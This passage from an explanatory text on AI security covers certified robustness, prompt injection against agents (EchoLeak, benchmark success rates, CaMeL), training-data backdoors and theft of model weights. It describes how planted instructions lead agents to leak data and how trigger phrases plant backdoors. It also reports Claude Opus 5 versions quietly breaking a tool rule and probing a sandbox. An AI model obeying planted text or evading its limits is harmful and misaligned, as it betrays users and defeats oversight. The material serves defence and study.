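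Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the underlying classifier gives the top answer to a noisy copy. With two classes, the system's answer stays the same for every change to the image that is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

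The proof depends on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. Because they overlap, the top answer cannot suddenly disappear. Cohen and colleagues showed that a change of size r can reduce its probability, at worst, to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a change of size 1 can reduce the top answer's share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. A change of size 1.2 could reduce it to 47%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

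Nobody knows p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and any certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Giving an answer without a certificate needed about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. It includes changing one of a pixel's three colour values from its minimum to its maximum (size 1), but not turning a whole pixel from black to white (size √3, or about 1.73). An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of size 1.16 spread evenly over all of them moves each by less than one brightness step out of 255.

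The certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. If the X-ray software misses a tumour, it may also miss it in every slightly altered version of the image, and the certificate would still be valid. The certificate does not cover rotation, cropping or any other change larger than R. An attacker may also be able to make the vote so close that the system declines to answer, which is a problem if a hospital depends on the system.

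Larger guarantees reduce accuracy because they require more noise, which hides details the classifier needs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 1.0, these figures fell to 37% and 57%.

RobustBench lists a model with a different kind of guarantee, a proof that covers changes of up to 8 steps on CIFAR-10. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and AutoAttack gives 32.64%, so there is little doubt about the true figure. But its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. The highest-ranked model is much more useful, though nobody has proved that a new attack won't lower its robust accuracy of 73.71%.

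### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences against altered inputs study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Real attackers seldom need to hide their changes from people. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can evade a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers don't mind the visible change. Other attackers need only an input that looks unsuspicious, so they can start from any image instead of altering a given one.

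The criticism applies to the dishonest clinic that wants insurers to pay for needless treatment. It could upload another patient's X-ray that shows a real tumour, without altering any pixels. The software would read the image correctly and the fraud would succeed, even if its robust accuracy were 100%.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) physically tested published methods for hiding road signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods, although an attack worked every time against certain functions.

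Much of the difference may arise because a car that has recognised a sign keeps it in memory until it has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. A sticker with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign on only 35% of approaches. A fake sign needs to be recognised only once, so with a 10% chance at each of ten such moments, it would appear on 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

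These results show that altered inputs can defeat commercial products. They also support Gilmer and colleagues' demand for realism, because the attacks used stickers instead of invisible pixel changes, and testing the model alone was very misleading about how the car would behave.

Newer evidence shows why an attacker might want an alteration to be invisible. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, studied chatbots that interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Slightly altered images led the chatbots to misidentify people or accept pictures that their filters should have refused. The attacks used techniques known for about a decade, and their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. People ask these systems whether a news photograph is real or who appears in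 it. An invisible alteration lets them trust a wrong answer, when a visible one might have warned them. Gilmer and colleagues asked for concrete cases of this sort, but this one concerns people's trust in chatbots and does not justify every earlier paper.

The small-change test is also worth keeping for a mathematical reason. An attacker who can make every small change, and other changes as well, is at least as strong as one limited to small changes. Failing the test is therefore enough to reject a claim of security against the stronger attacker, although passing it is not enough to support that claim. This reasoning does not apply to an attacker who places a sticker at the roadside, because that person cannot make every small change to the value of each pixel in the car's camera.

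A clinic that uploads image files to X-ray software can alter every number in them, so a test of the software's security claim should include small pixel changes, with attacks adapted to its defences. The test should also include swapped and relabelled scans, which the software can counter by checking whose lungs each scan shows.

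## Protecting AI agents from instructions hidden in what they read

A dishonest clinic can attack X-ray software only through the images the software analyzes, and the most it can achieve is a wrong reading. An AI agent is more exposed because it reads emails, web pages and files written by strangers, and it can act on what it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such text to make the agent work against its user or operator.

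Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort incoming referral letters, and the agent can look up patient records and send email. One letter contains a hidden instruction to forward some patients' records to an outside address. A clerk who noticed it would call the security office, but the agent may send the records.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into the boxes of web forms, and carelessly written sites ran them. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so it never treats the text as a command. This largely solved the problem wherever they applied it.

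A language model has no separate entrance for data. Software joins the operator's instructions s, the user's request u and the outside document d into one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to work out what text should come next:

p(next piece of text | s, u, d)

Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input and train the model to give more authority to the system prompt and the user's request than to the documents it reads. But the markers belong to the same sequence as the text they separate, and the model learned from examples how much weight to give them, so it can give an unusual document more authority than the developers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that, for this reason, nobody may ever be able to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, a similar attack on databases.

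Teaching the model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it much less useful, because people ask agents to follow a repair manual or to make the changes that a colleague requested by email. "Please send the records to Dr Weber" may be a proper request in one letter and a fraud in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants.

A planted instruction can do more harm when the AI system that reads it has tools. If a chatbot that can only talk is fooled, the user gets a bad answer and may notice, but an agent with an email account may send out records before anyone looks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes injections as especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act for the user. Injections also spread easily, since one planted text on a public web page can affect every agent that reads the page.

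### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak confidential material by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send confidential text to the attacker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites this flaw, known as EchoLeak, as data theft that needed no action from the user.

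Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it before it became public in June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had not affected any customers.

Nobody had given Copilot permission to send files to strangers, but the data got out when it displayed an answer. Few people would have counted displaying an answer as one of the assistant's tools. The researchers' email also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The repair fixed one vulnerability in one product, but Copilot's model still received employees' questions and outsiders' emails as a single text. Developers therefore also measure how often a model follows planted instructions in general.

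### What a success rate depends on

The attack success rate, or the share of attacks that succeed, can vary widely between settings for a single model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, attackers made 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment and never succeeded. In another test, where the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

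Those last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's July test of the same kind. They appear to be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, whereas 17.8% is the success rate of a single attempt.

A fixed test replays attacks that people devised earlier, often against other models, so it can make a model look safer than an adaptive attack would. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

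### The Gray Swan benchmark

In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government testing bodies and several AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which a successful attack does something irreversible, such as leaking private data or transferring money. Participants in a competition had searched for attacks on leading models, and Anthropic used 1,130 that had worked well across several of them. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards.

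A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For 15 attempts, this gives about 3.0% when p is 0.2% and 7.2% when p is 0.5%. The reported figures are lower, and rounding cannot explain the whole difference, because even 0.15%, the smallest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

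The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeeded in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeeded 5.6% of the time in the last one. The average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2%. In the weak scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 58% of the time, which averages out at 2.1% over all 28 scenarios. These numbers are invented, and other uneven patterns would fit as well. Similar attacks have a similar effect, since a model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist the next.

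This unevenness leaves a few users with most of the risk. In the invented example, a company whose agent does one of the 27 safe jobs is safe from these attacks, but if its agent does the remaining job, an attacker who tries 15 times will probably succeed. The 2.0% figure wouldn't tell a company whether its agent's job was one of the safe ones.

At a 0.2% success rate, 100,000 attacked tasks with one attempt each would produce about 200 successful attacks. With 15 attempts at each task, the number would be about 2,000. These expected totals hold even if the attempts are not independent, but if some kinds of task are more vulnerable than others, most of the successful attacks will affect people who use agents for those tasks. If one task in a thousand contained an attack, the 200 successes would be spread over 100 million tasks.

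Attacks may succeed more or less often in practice than they did in the benchmark. Anthropic chose unusually effective attacks, so a crude attempt copied from the internet should succeed less often, but someone who studies Opus 5 and designs an attack for it might succeed more often.

On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but how it handled safeguards did not favour its own models, because it tested competitors through their public services, which may include extra protection.

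### One model in three settings

Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refined their methods on the test scenarios. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and graphical-interface tests, and ten in the browser test. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before acting.

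| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 improved on its predecessor in all three settings. On the graphical interface, attackers eventually succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against Opus 4.6 in February and in one of 14 (7.1%) against Opus 5 in July. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the attackers' methods may have changed between the two tests. In the coding tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February, but 7% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in July, most likely because it faced a stronger attack.

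The graphical-interface result shows how uneven the danger can be. About 15 of 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. If every attempt had carried the same risk, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success. The test is also smaller than the 2,800 attempts suggest, because they repeat only 14 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the tasks people give such agents, finding one weak scenario would be compatible with the agent being vulnerable in up to about 30% of such tasks, at 95% confidence.

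In the browser test, Opus 5's perfect score came from a combination of safeguards called auto mode. A "probe" examines what the agent has just read and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. A second model, a classifier, blocks actions that look dangerous. These safeguards mattered more than the choice of model in this test, since they worked almost as well for weaker models. Auto mode cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8, and from 29.7% to zero for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

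Anthropic says an attack has to defeat the two layers independently, but a planted request that looks like a natural part of the user's task may get past both. Probes alone cut successful attacks on Opus 5 by about two thirds in the coding test, but made no measurable difference on the graphical interface with extended thinking off.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. A direct attack puts hostile instructions in the conversation itself, while an indirect attack puts them in a document, web page or tool output. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks was about 2.9%, more than a hundred times the rate for direct ones. Indirect attacks are the main concern for an agent that reads letters from strangers.

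ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT company, gives a failure rate of 8.5% against indirect attacks for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. That figure for Opus 5 is 24 times its single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. The model has not become worse, and a different set of attacks is the likeliest explanation.

Even the type of tool can change the result. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 in OpenAI's test of connectors, which link a model to services such as online file storage. It scored 0.910 in the test of function calling, in which the model calls software functions that a developer supplies. The second score is more relevant to a company that connects an agent to its own software.

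Anthropic and OpenAI introduced successors to these models in November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026; *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Customers who switch may not get a model that is safer in every setting. In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. In the July browser test, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 was the weaker of the two on the Gray Swan test.

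### Two ways to reduce the harm

A rough formula helps to compare the defences:

expected harm = attacked tasks × success rate × average harm per success

Developers lower the attacks' success rate by training the model on tasks with planted instructions and rewarding it for carrying on with what the user asked. This method needs no list of forbidden actions, protects the model in jobs the developers never considered, and causes the user little or no inconvenience. The browser rate fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5, which shows how much a new model can improve. But training can't guarantee that the model will resist the next attack, for the same reason that a high test score can't guarantee that it will handle unfamiliar inputs.

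Other defences limit the harm a deceived agent can do. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which each program and person gets only the access their job needs. The hospital's agent does not need to send email if it only sorts letters, and even if it has to send email, it might not need patient records. In 2025 Meta proposed a simple version of this principle for agents, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of three properties: reading untrusted text, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside.

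EchoLeak shows why this rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Copilot read outsiders' emails and had access to private files, and displaying its answers turned out to be a way to communicate with the outside. An operator has to look for every route by which data can leave, including ones nobody thinks of as tools.

Isolation blocks such routes by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and the internet. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI limited the network access of ChatGPT agent's tool for running code, according to the company's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. An attacker who took control of that tool could not use it to send data wherever they liked.

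Software has to enforce these limits, because a written rule may not be enough. Anthropic describes two episodes in which versions of Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions without any attacker involved. In one, the instructions forbade the model to fetch web pages by a certain method. The model considered the rule, talked itself out of following it, and fetched a page that way without telling the user. In the other, it tried to reach the internet from inside a sandbox by exploiting a weakness, but the request failed because this sandbox did not have that weakness. Such attempts made up under 0.01% of monitored outputs. If GPT-6 Astra's unprompted attacks in the AISI simulations had been real, the same limits would also have contained them, as long as the limits covered the channels the model used.

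### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Least privilege doesn't help when a task needs private data, outside text and a way to act. For such tasks, researchers have tried to separate commands from data, as databases do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a doctor tells the hospital's agent to send Ms Keller's scan report to the specialist named in her referral letter. CaMeL would handle this request with two language models and an ordinary program that connects them.

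1. The first model sees only the doctor's request. It writes a short plan in code: find the letter, get the specialist's address from it, find the report, send the report to that address.
2. The second model reads the letter and returns an address. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction cannot make it do anything except return the wrong text.
3. The program carries out the plan and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
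4. Before each action, the program checks the hospital's rules. If reports may go only to doctors in an approved directory, it refuses to send one to an unknown address.

A planted sentence in the letter cannot add a step, because the first model wrote the plan without access to the letter. It could still replace the specialist's address with the attacker's, so the design also needs the records and the rules. Security depends on the program's checks, so it holds even if the second model treats every false statement it reads as true.

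The guarantee covers only actions that the rules address. If the letter gives a false medical history and the doctor asks for a summary, CaMeL will pass on the false history. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets reports go to any address would not stop a report from going to an attacker.

### The cost in usefulness

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. With CaMeL, the models also processed nearly three times as much text on a typical task, which makes the agent slower and more expensive.

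An agent cannot plan some of the lost tasks without first reading the outside text. For example, if the user says "Do whatever the email from the travel agency asks", the first model cannot write the steps without the email's contents. Engineering cannot make that request completely safe, because the user has let whoever wrote the email decide what the agent does.

Simpler designs leave the agent able to do less. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six. In the most restrictive, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never receives the result. Such an agent could direct a patient to the right hospital department. Because it reads no documents, text in a document could not mislead it, but it also could not summarise a letter. All six designs follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that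 text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

Asking a person to confirm risky actions preserves more of the agent's abilities, but someone who has approved 300 harmless requests this week may not read the next one carefully. If a deceived agent describes its own action, it may write "send report to specialist", so the software should show the actual address and attachment. Isolation can make confirmations rarer and therefore more noticeable. Anthropic said in 2025 that a sandbox for its coding agent had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no damage inside the sandbox.

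### Is the problem close to solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, will probably never be fully solved. Seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compared that statement with Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but noted that this result depends on auto mode.

OpenAI's statement and the test result are compatible because OpenAI was talking about every attack that anyone might invent, while Anthropic counted successes among the attacks in one test. By the 3/n rule, finding no weak scenario among 129 would put the true share of weak scenarios below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but only if the 129 were a random sample of real situations and attackers did not improve. Anthropic selected the scenarios. It says its attackers had advantages that real ones usually lack,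 since they could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts without the risk of being noticed. Anthropic had not yet finished setting up the public bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is evidence that the problem is not yet solved. This benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says that its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has successfully attacked. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise them. Still, long tasks give an agent more outside text to read and more chances to act on it, and companies increasingly want agents for such tasks.

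Training and filters will probably never guarantee that an agent ignores hidden instructions, given how models receive text, but a guarantee matters much less for some tasks than for others. The hospital could reasonably let an agent with a 0.2% failure rate summarise referral letters, as long as a clerk can compare each summary with the letter. It should not let the agent send records to any address it finds in a letter, because at the same failure rate, 100,000 attacked letters could lead to 200 leaks. Checking addresses against the hospital's directory would stop leaks to unknown addresses, though it would delay some emails.

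## Securing training data, software and model weights

A rule that lets an agent send reports only to doctors in an approved directory is useless if an attacker can edit the directory. Every test and safeguard described so far has a similar weakness, because the model, its training data and the programs that check its actions are files on ordinary computers. Someone who breaks into those computers can change or copy the files.

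Protecting training data, software and model weights is mostly ordinary software security, but AI systems add two difficulties. Nobody can find an intruder's changes by reading billions of weights, and anyone whose web page ends up in the training data gains a little influence over the model without breaking into a system.

### What the main guides add

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, known as AI 100-2, sorts attackers partly by whether they control the training data, the model, the source code, or only the queries sent to a finished system. Ordinary security guidance is mostly about intruders and offers little help against someone who wrote part of the training data but never entered the network. The taxonomy's current edition, from March 2025, covers generative models and agents in more detail than the 2023 edition. It explains the attacks and the known limits of the defences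 but does not provide a checklist.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the American agency CISA published their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023 with agencies from other countries. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. Their main addition is that suppliers should be responsible for security problems their customers could not have found or fixed. A hospital, for example, cannot inspect the inside of a model it buys.

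The European standards body ETSI turned advice of this kind into rules that an assessor can check. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the deletion of a retired model. For each principle, it gives the main responsibility to the developer, the operator who runs the system, or the custodian who controls the data. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the British and American guidelines and on a British code of practice. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. It is separate from the CEN-CENELEC draft on Article 15 of the AI Act.

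The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires operators to log what users and the system do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. It also requires developers to test a system's security before release, but only recommends that they hire independent testers.

ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, describes attacks step by step, using real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. MITRE already had a widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, and ATLAS adds the steps that apply only to AI, such as getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. It also lists countermeasures. A team planning a security test of the X-ray software can use ATLAS to check that it has not missed a whole type of attack.

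### From training data to a running service

The table follows the X-ray software from its first training image to daily use.

| Stage | What an attacker might do | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant harmful examples | Record where each item came from, check it, and limit who can change it |
| Outside software and models | Slip malicious code or an altered model into a component that the developer downloads | Review components, fix their versions, and verify hashes and signatures |
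| Development and training | Steal passwords, change code or read patient images | Separate environments, minimal access rights and careful handling of secrets |
| Finished model | Copy the weights or replace them | Encryption, a short list of authorised people, and signing |
| Running service | Break in, overload it, or query it until its answers reveal how it works | Isolation, limits on queries, logging and penetration testing |

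A provenance record shows where data came from and when the developer obtained it. For public data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record doesn't prevent poisoning, but if someone reports that a website carried poisoned pages in March, the developer can use the record to find out whether it copied them.

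A stronger check uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under the algorithms now in use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some large image collections were lists of web addresses. Some of the domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. For about $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images, or 40,000 pictures. If the list includes each image's original hash, the downloading program can reject any picture that has changed since.

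ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they give to others. But a hash on the same website as the model is weak protection, since an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature is safer because the publisher creates it with a secret key kept elsewhere, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the key and has not changed since it was signed, but not that the model was good to begin with.

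An older but still common format for model files can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a hospital that downloads a model to try it out may be running a stranger's program. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and their descriptions, which stops the file from running code, but those numbers can still encode harmful behaviour. ETSI therefore requires companies to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use.

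During development, the most useful things to steal are often secrets, meaning the passwords and digital keys that programs use to log in to databases and cloud services. Programmers sometimes write secrets into the code, where anyone with access to it can read them. Secrets management means keeping them in a protected store that supplies them to programs when needed. Secrets should preferably expire soon, for example after an hour, so that a thief who finds one in old files cannot use it.

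Isolation limits what an intruder can reach from the first computer they take over. Under the ETSI standard, non-public training data may be present only in the training and development environments. For example, an attacker who breaks into the page where clinics upload X-rays should not find an archive of patient training data there.

In a penetration test, a system's owner hires people to try to break into it. The test finds combinations of weaknesses that a checklist misses, such as an old test account whose password also opens the model store. As with any threat model, the results cover only the attackers that the testers imitated.

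### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

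The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination, and trained each version three times with different random settings, for 72 models in all.

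The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model that had learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise write normally. Hidden behaviour activated by a trigger is called a backdoor.

The team measured how unpredictable the models' text became after the trigger, using a score called perplexity. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the text, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

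Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the diluting effect of the far greater amount of clean text they see. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained existing models further. In one experiment, the poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

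The study undermines the belief that a large training set is a defence in itself, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can corrupt a leading chatbot. Its largest model was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

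*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a data-poisoning method that still worked after filtering by defenders who knew how it worked, and after another model had reworded every example. But backdoors can sometimes be detected in the finished model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a scanner can sometimes extract the trigger. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

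Without such a scanner, testers have to guess the trigger. If it is a three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years. Repeating a supplier's evaluations, as ETSI requires, will therefore catch a model that is generally bad but probably not one with a backdoor. An operator that can't rule out a backdoor should limit what the model can do, as it would for an agent that might obey a planted instruction.

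### A poisoned package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software send requests to many companies' language models. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. These versions collected cloud credentials, access keys and other secrets from the computers that installed them, and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their automated build system. The same attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. To check the software for weaknesses, the scanner ran in the same system that held the credentials for publishing new versions.

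PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours, but programs often install the newest version of a package automatically. Many victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, since other packages install it as a dependency. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Checking hashes would not have protected anyone who installed the new versions that day, because the attackers had published them through the project's real account and the hashes matched. Users of LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components. Specifying exact versions also delays security updates, so a company that does this has to review new versions regularly. Short-lived credentials would also have reduced the damage.

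This attack required no knowledge of machine learning. AI companies were attractive targets because their build systems hold credentials for expensive computers, private data and, in some cases, model weights.

### Why weights need special protection

Training a leading model is expensive, but anyone with suitable hardware can run the resulting files. A thief gets the model without the company's filters, monitoring or power to close an account, and the company cannot take the copy back. With a stolen copy of the X-ray software's weights, the dishonest clinic could prepare its altered images in private, and the 1,000-attempt limit in the security claim would no longer restrict it.

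A company can't secure a model's weights just by storing them offline, because every server that answers questions has to load them. ETSI's standard covers this problem only briefly. It requires developers to apply "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and physical break-ins as well as hacking. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably stop.

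| Level | Attackers | Most effort they would spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable states' routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
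| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company using the scale must state which attackers it expects to stop, and can then choose its defences to match. Against criminals and insiders, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access, and checking for employees who might steal the weights. Against states, it also recommends measures such as fully isolated networks and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

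A limit on outgoing data works because model weights are much larger than the answers a model sends. If a model's trillion weights occupy two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under five hours at one gigabit per second. If the hardware lets out only one megabit per second, the copy takes 185 days, which gives the company far more time to notice. Even if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, the copy would still take 46 days. The limit also has to leave room for the service's legitimate answers, so it is harder to set for a company with millions of customers.

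### What developers claim to withstand

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest models. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing weights. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company. The standard is close to RAND's level 3, though Anthropic uses its own definitions. Its measures include requiring two people to approve any access to weights and limiting outgoing data.

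xAI said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated attacker other than a state from stealing its critical model information. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale directly. In its 2025 versions, the recommended level rises from 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks to 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are goals for models with particular abilities, which is different from a statement that Google has reached them.

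RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic repeated that judgement in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety policy.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these claims, because a full description of the defences would help attackers. The incidents of 2026, in which developers' own models broke into other organisations during tests, are a reason for some scepticism. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) argue in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that basic precautions would probably have prevented these break-ins. Because monitoring was poor, the developers noticed most of the incidents only long afterwards. These failures were in test environments, and a company may guard its weights much more carefully. But in both places it needs to notice when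 something leaves that should not.

### The case for releasing weights

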